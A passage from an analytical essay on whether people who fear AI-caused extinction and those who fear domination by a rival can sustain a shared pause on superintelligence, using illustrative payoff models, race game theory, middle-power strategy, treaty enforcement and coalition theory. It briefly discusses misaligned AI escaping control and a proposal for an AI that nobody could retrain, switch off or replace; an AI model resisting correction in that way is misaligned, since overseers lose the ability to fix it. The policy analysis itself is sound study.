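The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Both camps choose the pause, but for different reasons. The last two rows show the causes of the gap between the value of development and a perfect outcome worth 1. Almost all of the loss comes from misalignment for the extinction camp, while about 85 percent comes from a rival's control for the domination camp.

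We can put Ruthenis's point about racing in the same terms. Suppose the domination camp could raise q from 0.2 to 0.6 by racing, but racing also raised p from 0.1 to 0.6. Development would then be worth 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 0.272, which is less than without racing, even though the camp's chance of winning had tripled. If racing raised p only to 0.3, development would be worth 0.476, which is more than without racing but still less than the pause.

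The extinction camp also stops supporting a pause at a higher value of v than the domination camp does, 0.475 compared with 0.324. With these numbers, if ordinary life or the pause itself became less attractive, the extinction camp would withdraw its support first.

### What delay costs people now alive

A value of 0.6 implies that the best superintelligence would be less than twice as good as a pause. Many people expect far more from superintelligence, especially cures for disease and ageing.

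Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 years if aligned AI kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once with a chance p of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97 percent.

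On these assumptions, never building superintelligence is worth 40/1,400, or about 0.03, and both camps should want to build it. With the domination camp's other numbers, development would still beat 0.03 unless r were below about minus 0.2, meaning a rival's rule was clearly worse than death.

But few people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. If people value each year 3 percent less than the year before, Bostrom's medium rate, a life is worth roughly 1 divided by the sum of the yearly risk of death and 0.03. With 40 years left, the yearly risk is 1/40, and a life without superintelligence is worth 18.2 discounted years, compared with 32.6 after a successful launch. The ratio is 0.56, close to the assumed 0.6.

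The same calculation gives 0.66 for someone who expects to live another 60 years, but about 0.24 for someone who expects another ten. It gives 0.28 for someone with 40 years left whose life would be twice as good with aligned AI. The last two figures are below the value that either camp puts on development. So an old, ill or poor member of either camp who thought only of their own prospects could rationally want superintelligence soon, even while sharing the camp's fears. Bostrom also concludes that such people should prefer an early launch. He adds that if policy gives extra weight to people who are worse off, the best launch date for society moves earlier too.

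Age alone does not determine whether someone should prefer a pause. Many old people care about their grandchildren, as Bostrom notes, and some expect AI to kill them before old age does. In *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom, Olle Häggström describes being 58 and worrying that an AI apocalypse will keep him from reaching 65. For someone with a p of 0.9, development is worth at most 0.1, so even with ten years left they should prefer to wait.

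There is also a third option between launching now and never launching, which is to launch after a delay. In Bostrom's basic timing model, with no discounting, safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is about four years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little.

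An initial risk of 10 percent that falls by a tenth each year also justifies no delay. The model therefore doesn't support a pause for the domination camp, whose p is 0.1. This is because it leaves out domination. Bostrom considers only when superintelligence arrives and sets aside who would benefit from it, although a sick person whom the winning side despises cannot count on getting the cure.

Matthew Barnett, who has written at length against delaying AI, objects that a pause would allow deaths that AI could have prevented. If about 68 million people die each year and AI-enabled medicine could have saved them all, a ten-year pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3 percent of the world's population. In Barnett's example, the pause cuts the chance of extinction only from 2 percent to 1 percent, so people now alive would be worse off on average. For a ten-year pause to save as many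 of them as it lets die, it would have to reduce the risk by about 8 percentage points. That is a sixth of the risk the extinction camp sees but nearly all of the misalignment risk the domination camp sees, so the domination camp's case for a pause has to rest on preventing domination.

Barnett's figure is an upper bound because it assumes that a superintelligence would save everyone from its first day and that its controllers would want it to. Medicine may also improve during a pause. Bostrom accepts that if an effective treatment for ageing were in sight without superintelligence, waiting as long as 50 years might make sense, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. Young people are also much less likely to die during a delay. A 25-year-old American man has roughly a 4 percent chance of dying before 45.

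These calculations also leave out everyone not yet born. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered and was isolating one part of a complicated moral question. People who care about later generations have a much stronger reason to avoid extinction or permanent rule, and v is higher for them.

### Keeping the option to build later

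Much of a pause's appeal is that people can end it and still build superintelligence, whereas nobody can reverse extinction or lock-in. The option to build it later comes too late for people who die during the pause. For everyone else, v includes the value of ordinary life and the chance of a better launch after the pause.

The figure of 0.6 for v could combine a 60 percent chance that superintelligence is never built, an outcome worth 0.5, with a 40 percent chance of a launch after the pause, worth 0.75 because people had used the time well (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6). If the pause became a permanent ban, v would fall to 0.5. Both camps would still prefer the ban to development, though the extinction camp would prefer it only slightly.

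Bostrom takes the possibility of a permanent ban seriously. Each time a launch date arrives, people may postpone it. He also suggests that the people who decide may always be those who lose little by waiting. If they are neither very old nor very ill, decades of delay suit them, and by the end of those decades a new group with its own reasons for waiting has replaced them. A tightly enforced world treaty would make a permanent ban more likely, because no country could continue development outside it.

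The option could also lose value. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, development might resume with a sudden jump in capability, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. At worst, the necessary hardware would become so common that nobody could control who built superintelligence. If a later launch were worth only 0.3 for reasons like these, v would drop to 0.42, and the extinction camp would do better to build now. The domination camp would still prefer the pause, so the alliance would split.

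A later launch is better only if something improves in the meantime. Alignment would improve through research, but it is less clear what would make a takeover less likely, since time alone doesn't make governments more trustworthy. Unless the pause produces safeguards or agreements between rivals, the domination camp mainly gains more years of ordinary life. That may be enough for people who expect a rival to win.

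### Whether a pause is on offer

The argument so far treats v as the value of a pause that works. But people today can only campaign for a pause, and the campaign may fail. Even if Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, it would not bind other countries. A volunteer who replied to Dickens reported that meetings with three Arizona politicians had gone well, and that one, a member of Congress, already quietly supported a ban. That is some evidence that politicians will listen, but much more would be needed to get a treaty that China and the United States would both observe.

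Ruthenis thinks a large enough coalition could impose a ban on countries that refused to join. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would be willing to bomb another country's data centres, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation, and countries outside the coalition would know this. The threat might work against a small state, but it is much less convincing against a major nuclear power that could bury and defend its data centres. It also requires governments to be very confident of the danger, and few have shown any sign that they are.

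Bostrom lists many ways in which an attempt at a pause could leave people worse off. Development might move to less scrupulous developers or to secret programmes. If people ignored a warning and no disaster followed, they might ignore the next one too. The chance of success therefore matters even to someone who prefers a pause to development. If a failed campaign only wasted effort, that person would have reason to try even with a small chance of success.

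Two of the possibilities on Bostrom's list should especially worry the domination camp. A pause that exempted national security would move the work from companies to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps a greater risk of a coup. An authority strong enough to inspect every large data centre in the world could itself lead to permanent rule. The domination camp should therefore put v well below 0.6 for either kind of pause.

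Suppose that a failed attempt at a pause reduces the value of development by 0.075 for each camp. For the extinction camp, development would then be worth 0.4 instead of 0.475. If a successful pause is worth 0.6, trying for one is worthwhile for this camp when the chance of success is above 37.5 percent, since 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.475. The domination camp needs only about a 21 percent chance, because it values unrestrained development less. Both thresholds would rise if failure did more damage, for instance if a rival continued development after one's own side had stopped.

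Timing also affects the odds. *Stop AI Now* argues that stopping gets harder every day, as AI companies become richer, data centres multiply and society comes to depend on the technology. Bostrom would rather move quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before deploying it at scale, because researchers would learn most from studying the real system. In his models, the best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years. He doesn't offer this as a policy recommendation.

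Pausing too early could also make people less willing to pause again if they saw nothing useful come of it. Dai answers that there can be more than one pause. An early one could set up the inspections and create the precedent that a later one would need.

An indefinite pause on superintelligence would allow some of what Bostrom wants, because it does not require an immediate halt to all AI research. Developers could continue building systems up to roughly human level and use them to work on alignment and on safeguards against takeover. But as *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out, this plan depends on stopping before AI starts to improve itself very quickly. AIs are likely to become good at AI research before they become good at philosophy, so developers would probably have to stop before the harder problems were solved. Governments would have to prepare the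 pause in advance and carry it out just when the leading developers were closest to success.

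## Why fear of a rival can also be a reason to reject a pause

The governments that a pause would require to stop would also have the best chance of building superintelligence first. Such a government can fear a rival's superintelligence as much as anyone and conclude that it should build its own before the rival does. Fear of domination would then lead only those who expect to lose the race to support a pause.

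*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes a race but gives an example of how a government could reason its way into one. Suppose the United States will soon be able to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese military dominance as just as bad as human extinction. A government that puts its own survival first will then build the system and accept the risk to everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view, which few governments would be likely to share. When discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

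### How enmity raises the risk of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when several teams reason this way. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. So e = 1 − r, where r is the value of a rival's aligned AI.

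Each team then picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. A slightly less careful team is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end in disaster. The more a team minds losing, the more safety it will give up. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the risk of disaster is

1 − µ/(en)

where n is the number of teams and µ is the top of the range from which their capabilities are drawn. A low µ means that cutting corners matters more than skill. Once µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

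With two teams and a µ of 0.5, the risk is 75 percent at an enmity of 1, 50 percent at an enmity of 0.5, and zero at 0.25. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is 80 percent. In this model, fear of domination leads people to race, and racing causes the disaster that the extinction camp fears.

In the model, the risk rises when both teams know each other's capabilities, from 75 to 83 percent at an enmity of 1 and from 50 to 67 percent at 0.5. A leader that knows its rival is close has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to. This is a problem for a pause that relies on inspections, because if the pause broke down, each side might have learned from the inspections how close the other was. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity instead, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

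### When a capable state would pause

The teams in that model can be more or less careful, but they can't agree to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when two self-interested states would choose a moratorium. Each state can pause or race. The winner's AI is completely safe if that state paused, and carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it raced. They base the 15 percent on surveys of researchers. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control.

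Four other quantities determine the choice:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is the damage from a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1, and both states suffer it whoever caused it.
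- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 percent when the states are equal. If one state races while the other pauses, it multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). When the states are otherwise equal and σ is 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

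A state must therefore weigh a better chance of winning against a 15 percent chance of ruin. If P is its chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P) − 1

and it should pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P) − 1

These formulas give the following thresholds for C:

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
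|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal to its rival, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Equal to its rival, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader with an 88 percent chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | At any cost | 1.35 |
| Follower with a 12 percent chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

When the states are equal, as in the first row, each races whatever the other does if C is below 1.59, which Roussel and colleagues call "preemption". Between 1.59 and 8.86, each state wants to do what the other does, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does ("safe harmony").

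The fourth situation, subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The leader in the table would probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from racing and will pause at any C above 1.35. If both paused, the follower would have a 12 percent chance of winning. Racing while the leader pauses would raise that to about 38 percent, so the follower races at any C below 3.56. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader therefore pauses and the follower tries to overtake it.

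The third row shows that uncertainty makes a pause easier, since a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning. A pause should therefore become harder as superintelligence gets closer. If governments became surer of how to build it, they would need to fear a catastrophe more before stopping.

### Two fears pulling in opposite directions

A higher C favours pausing and a higher W favours racing. The thresholds depend only on the ratio W/(1 + C), which is the same as enmity in the older model, so a state's choice depends on r, which equals 1 − W/(1 + C). If the states are equal and σ is 0.1, a state should pause only if r is at least 0.61 when its rival pauses, or at least 0.90 when its rival races.

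The extinction camp's earlier figure for r was 0.9, just high enough that a state should stop regardless of what its rival does. The domination camp's figure was 0.2, which means a state should race even if its rival has already stopped. A citizen with the same view can still reasonably want a pause, because few citizens can do much to change who wins, while a powerful state can raise its own chance of winning by racing.

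This result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. If the risk were 50 percent, an equal state would pause alongside a pausing rival even if it put r at 0, because racing would exchange one roughly even gamble for another. Governments that hate each other could therefore agree to stop if they thought racing was dangerous enough.

The result also depends on what a pause means. In this model, if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, but does so safely. Because the states are equal, each is as likely as before to end up under the other's AI, so the pause doesn't reduce the risk of domination. An indefinite pause would hold off both extinction and domination. Suppose such a pause is worth 0.6 to each state and r is 0.2. A mutual race is worth 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.51, so both states prefer the indefinite pause.

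Each state would still be tempted to cheat on a pause. If one secretly raced while the other had stopped, it would be certain to win, and its gamble would be worth 0.85. If discovery led back to a mutual race worth 0.51, cheating would still be the better choice unless the chance of discovery was above about 74 percent. So a state that fears domination can prefer an indefinite pause only if it is fairly sure that cheating by either side would be caught.

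Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit that year. This evidence shows concern about the harm from losing control (C), but it doesn't show that C has risen relative to the value of winning (W). AI progress makes both look larger, and if they rise together, the incentive to race may hardly change.

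### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions that lead people to recommend a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. They argue that if both are true, a state trying to win would have to get past three dangers.

The first is war. If a rival knew that an American superintelligence would make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but something so large would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be too close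 to leave time for safety. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the system would protect the American lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war might still lose control of the AI it built. To overpower every other military and every other AI, that AI would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

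Success would also endanger democracy at home. The company, project leader or security officials in control would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over China. A race would increase this danger because the work would have to be fast and secret.

These dangers change the opening example. If each of the three had an independent 10 percent chance of ruining the attempt, racing would have a 27 percent chance of failing, more than the 20 percent risk of holding back. But the threat to democracy would matter more to voters than to the few people who expected to be in charge. The president makes the decision, and a president who would control the superintelligence might not count that threat as a danger.

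Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still be enough. Satellites can already detect large data centres, and Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI.

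Supporters of racing would dispute the value of 2 for winning alone. If it were 12, each state would race whatever the other did. The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out is also doubtful, since the leading companies are working towards superintelligence with general-purpose models that they sell to ordinary customers. And some scholars don't accept that racing is destabilising. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating development could make relations between the powers more stable.

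### Whether the winner would gain decisive power

A state has less reason to race if winning wouldn't let it dominate anyone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step in capability would give a state complete control over rivals one step behind. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and such a lead would be hard to keep. Followers can often catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance, partly by training their own models on outputs from the leader's. Well-resourced states can probably steal models from today's companies. A state about to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

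A sudden burst of AI self-improvement could still produce a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same burst would make the AI harder for anyone to control, and a state can't dominate others with an AI that it doesn't control. They admit that none of these points is conclusive. In a model by the think tank RAND, competitors converge under some conditions, while gaps grow irreversibly under others. A leader might pull away because its AI speeds up further AI research, or because widespread use of AI generates money for more investment.

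Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to show how their arguments change the choice between racing and restraint. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because racing is dangerous, and the value of racing alone to 3 because winning may not bring decisive power.

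With those numbers, racing is no longer better in every case, but it is never worse. Against a rival that holds back, both choices are worth 3. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. A state that is at all unsure whether its rival will hold back should therefore still race, if its own choice has no effect on the rival's.

The case for restraint therefore relies on that effect, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also emphasise. A state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary. Suppose the rival had a 50% chance of holding back if the state raced. Racing would then be worth 2 on average, and restraint would be better if it raised that chance above two thirds. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no real race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and researchers and ideas still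 moved between countries. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

Doubts that superintelligence would give the winner decisive power also weaken the case for a pause among people who fear domination. If the winner couldn't dominate the losers, a rival's superintelligence would be less frightening and r would be higher. A government that accepted this would have less reason to race, but apart from the risk of misalignment, it would also have less reason to stop superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem because they assume the winner would have decisive power and argue that trying to win is too dangerous.

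Deterrence could also create something like a pause, without an agreement or trust between rivals. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would threaten to sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence. But as algorithms and chips improved, developers could eventually use data centres that are harder to spot. If cyberattacks also stopped working, only missiles would be left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a regime would probably be temporary, and they can't say whether it would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than a race would.

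### States that cannot win

Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea have almost no chance of building superintelligence first. If the winner lost control of it, they would die with everyone else. Otherwise, they would have no means of resisting the winner. Fear of extinction and fear of domination are therefore both reasons for them to stop superintelligence.

A middle power could ally itself with a superpower and hope that it wins the AI race, a strategy known as the Vassal's Wager. For this to work, the patron would have to win, avoid a major war, keep control of its AI, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forced it to. Suppose a middle power puts the chance of misalignment at 10 percent and values its patron's aligned AI at 0.8, the other superpower's at 0.2, misaligned AI at 0, and a pause at 0.6. If each superpower is equally likely to win, aligned AI is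 worth 0.5 on average, and the risk of misalignment lowers the value of development to 0.45, so the country should prefer the pause. It would have to be more than about 78 percent sure of its patron's victory to prefer the wager. A country that trusted its patron completely would need less certainty, so middle powers with different loyalties may disagree about a pause.

A country can enter such an alliance today without becoming subservient. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes how the United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and position to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme. Chatham House calls it a valued partner and "not a vassal state". But the UAE keeps that independence because it has things the United States still wants, and a superintelligence might let the United States do without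 them.

Middle powers could also build advanced AI together. Anton Leicht, whom Reed (2026) interviewed, estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies around $500 billion over four years. Leicht thinks they probably won't, because there is no business case and the United States could pressure them.

A more ambitious plan is for middle powers to try to stop the superpowers. Under one proposed agreement, members would refuse to sell AI hardware to non-members and would stop buying AI services from them. If a country crossed agreed limits on AI research, members would move together from stricter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so no superpower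 would need to join at the start. If enough countries joined, a superpower might prefer membership to isolation, especially if joining would leave its rival as the last one outside.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could seriously damage an AI programme by withholding chips or the machines that make them. But the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within several years, and a government that expected total victory soon might accept enormous economic losses in the meantime. The United States could also press its allies to leave a coalition that withheld supplies, and many of them depend on it for defence. The coalition would have to form before superintelligence looked close, when few governments would be worried enough to join.

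In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson recommends that middle powers bargain with the United States instead, supplying chips and diplomatic support in return for access to the best American AI. To make the bargain credible, they should be willing to turn to China if the United States refused. They could host American data centres, invest in American AI companies, and later demand a way to disable data centres in the United States if the US government broke the agreement.

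Davidson proposes that middle powers ask for a pause or slowdown if the United States still seemed likely to dominate. But he expects that the United States might refuse, since it would give up a lot by pausing if the risk of misalignment was low. He also sees a pause as a stopgap, because he thinks someone will eventually build superintelligence. He therefore proposes that middle powers demand an AI that refuses to help crush other countries.

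That demand could reassure the domination camp while increasing the risk the extinction camp fears. The promise would be binding only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it, so nobody could correct the AI if it turned out to be misaligned. Forethought acknowledges that such a commitment would permanently hand political and military power to an AI, and that outsiders would struggle to verify it.

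A commenter on Davidson's post argued that middle powers would do better to fight for a very long, perhaps permanent, ban, and that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes a ban less likely. Another feared that playing the superpowers against each other would cause chaos. Bargaining is probably easier to begin, since a single country can do it and gains something even if superintelligence never arrives. It also gives middle powers a stake in the American programme, which could make them less willing to oppose it later.

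### The power that a pause would create

People who fear domination may also fear whoever enforces the pause. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a pause by the United States alone would "empower bureaucracies" and give China an enormous advantage. An international agreement could prevent China from gaining that advantage but might give bureaucracies even more power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about misaligned AI. The United States and China would be the initial members of the treaty's Executive Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how states could use sanctions and asset restrictions to stop others from building superintelligence. If those failed,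 states could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities. A Brazilian or Indian official might reasonably object that the treaty would give authority to police the world to the two countries most likely to dominate it.

The draft treaty gives states some protection by letting them amend it, take disputes through a set process and withdraw in an orderly way. The two leading members would also watch each other, although they could still cooperate against everyone else. Withdrawal is a weak protection for a small country, which would then face sanctions and possibly attacks.

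The best reply to this objection compares the enforcers with the winner of a race. Katzke and Futerman point out that a race would put superintelligence in a few people's hands after a hurried, secret project. Under a treaty, the enforcers would have inspectors, sanctions and conventional weapons, and they would still depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. That is a lot of power, but people have removed governments that had as much. The comparison is less reassuring if the enforcers secretly keep their own AI programme.

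An exemption for military programmes would allow that. Advocates of a pause often say little about military and intelligence work, perhaps because they want to keep working with governments. In a treaty between rivals, each side would have strong reasons to insist that the treaty cover the other's military. Legislators passing a domestic law don't face that pressure and could more easily leave the exemption in.

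A pause could also protect the leading companies, which could keep selling the strongest permitted models and could afford compliance costs that would keep newcomers out. But a limit on capability gives competitors time to catch up. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that catching up is easier than advancing, the leaders' advantage should shrink while the pause lasts. A leading state's advantage could shrink in the same way, which gives it another reason to refuse a pause.

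Enforcement may become more intrusive over time. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would be harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many small sites or with much less computing power. An indefinite pause might begin with satellite photographs of a few large data centres and later require inspectors to monitor many ordinary computers. People who fear domination could support the early monitoring and still have good reason to resist what comes later.

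## What holds the two camps together

People who support the same pause can agree in different ways, and some kinds of agreement last longer than others. Scholars have described several kinds, mostly when writing about religious toleration, law and revolutions.

### Truces and shared principles

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls used the example of Catholics and Protestants who tolerated each other in parts of sixteenth-century Europe. Both faiths held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so neither thought toleration was right. They put up with it because neither could win, and either would have abandoned it once it was strong enough. Rawls called this a modus vivendi. He compared it to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Neither state gains by breaking the treaty for now, but each is ready to pursue its aims at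 the other's expense if circumstances change.

In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the arrangement for its own moral reasons. Rawls's test is whether that support would survive a shift in power. A Catholic might believe that faith is worthless unless people come to it freely, and a Protestant might believe that no ruler has authority over conscience. They still disagree about religion, but each would keep tolerating the other after winning a large majority.

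By definition, members of the domination camp would drop the pause if their own side were certain to control the result. Their support is therefore a modus vivendi, a compromise that lasts only while no side is sure of winning. But someone who thinks that no person or government should ever hold such power would want the pause even if their own side were ahead.

The extinction camp is harder to classify. Its members would want a pause even if their own country pulled far ahead, because a misaligned AI would be as dangerous to the winner as to the loser. Their support therefore passes Rawls's test, although their reason may be self-preservation rather than principle. But evidence that AI can be aligned could end that support even if the balance of power stayed the same. Rawls was thinking about disputes over religion and morality, which nobody expects an experiment to settle, whereas an alliance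 against superintelligence depends on a technical question as well as on the balance of power.

Rawls also thought that people who first accepted toleration as a truce could come to value it for its own sake. Rival governments might similarly get used to a pause and to inspecting each other's data centres. This would probably be harder, because people living under toleration had neighbours of the other faith and could remember religious wars, whereas a successful pause would prevent disasters that nobody has ever seen.

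### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people support the same decision for different reasons. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have obligations to nature, and others because an obscure plant might contain a useful medicine. They can pass the same law without agreeing on why. Sunstein thinks this is normal and often desirable, partly because nobody has to give up their deepest beliefs to get something done.

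The two camps seem to agree on stopping superintelligence while leaving out their reasons, which could get them into trouble over exceptions. Suppose a government proposed to let its army run one superintelligence in a sealed facility, with controls that most experts considered reliable. The extinction camp might accept this, but people who feared that government would be horrified. Their agreement wouldn't help them decide whether to allow the exception, because that depends on the reasons they had agreed to leave out.

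Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but not on what it requires. The drafters of a constitution may all endorse equality but disagree about almost every law that people challenge in its name. Such an agreement is easy to sign, but it leaves most of the disagreement to be settled later.

Members of a negative coalition unite mainly to reject a particular outcome. They disagree about most major issues and may share no principles or policies. Political scientists developed the idea to explain how revolutions bring together groups that want incompatible things.

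### The coalition that won in Ukraine

The Orange Revolution of 2004 is a rare case in which researchers could find out what the members of such a coalition believed. After a rigged presidential election, up to a million people gathered in Kyiv's main square and forced a new vote, which the opposition candidate Viktor Yushchenko won. Many observers took the protests as proof that Ukrainians had embraced democratic values.

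Beissinger (2013), in *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, checked this against two national surveys. The first covered 2,044 adults in December 2004, before the new vote. The second covered 1,801 adults in March 2005, soon after the revolution, and asked 357 questions on topics from land ownership to drinking habits. It also asked how people had voted and whether they had protested, so Beissinger could identify the revolutionaries, meaning those who had demonstrated and voted for Yushchenko. They made up 18.6 percent of respondents in that survey.

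Only 34 percent of the revolutionaries thought Ukraine needed a multiparty system, while 38 percent thought it didn't, and the rest were unsure. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of other Ukrainians. In the December survey, 40 percent of revolutionaries named the defence of a just, democratic society as one of the two main reasons people had protested.

The revolutionaries were just as divided over policy. Yushchenko's party favoured privatisation and closer ties with the West, but 56 percent of them opposed privatising large enterprises and only 46 percent wanted relations mainly with the West. Beissinger grouped 247 of them by their answers to nine policy questions and found three groups of roughly equal size: nationalists who favoured markets, nationalists who opposed them, and socialists.

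They did agree about the outgoing president, Leonid Kuchma. On a scale from 1 to 10, 60 percent gave him a 1 and 93 percent gave him 3 or less. The three groups' average scores were 1.7, 1.8 and 1.7.

Once Kuchma was gone, the coalition quickly broke up. Its leaders quarrelled, its supporters went back to their separate parties, and the people they had driven out were later elected back into office.

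The surveys may exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. People like to say they were on the winning side, and the share of revolutionaries in the December survey was only 13.6 percent. If that figure is more accurate, about a quarter of those who called themselves revolutionaries in March may not have been. But false claims would have to be far more common than that to explain why barely a third supported multiparty democracy.

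A coalition can also collapse without undoing what it achieved. Beissinger points out that the coalitions behind several of the 1989 revolutions broke up too, yet some of those countries built lasting, if fragile, democracies, helped by strong incentives from abroad. A treaty with inspections and penalties might likewise outlast the movement that campaigned for it.

Ukraine's revolutionaries had more in common than a hatred of Kuchma, since 92 percent considered Ukrainian their native language and 79 percent were proud to be citizens of Ukraine. Beissinger thinks this shared identity did much to hold them together. American opponents of superintelligence, by contrast, come from parties whose members often dislike each other intensely.

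The other, more encouraging difference is that opponents of superintelligence would still have a shared task after winning a pause, because somebody would always want to end it. The revolutionaries finished the one task they agreed on when they removed Kuchma, and then they had to govern together. A coalition that can agree only on what it opposes may be fairly well suited to defending a ban, as long as its members don't have to agree on how to enforce it.

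### What the signatories agreed to

The broadest public agreement so far is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026. It has 33 principles under five themes and treats the two fears separately. Its call to prohibit superintelligence, which repeats the conditions of the 2025 statement, comes under "Keeping Humans in Charge", along with off-switches and independent oversight. A separate theme, "Avoiding Concentration of Power", covers monopolies, the sharing of AI's benefits and societal lock-in. The other themes are the protection of human experience (especially childhood), individual liberty, and the accountability of AI companies.

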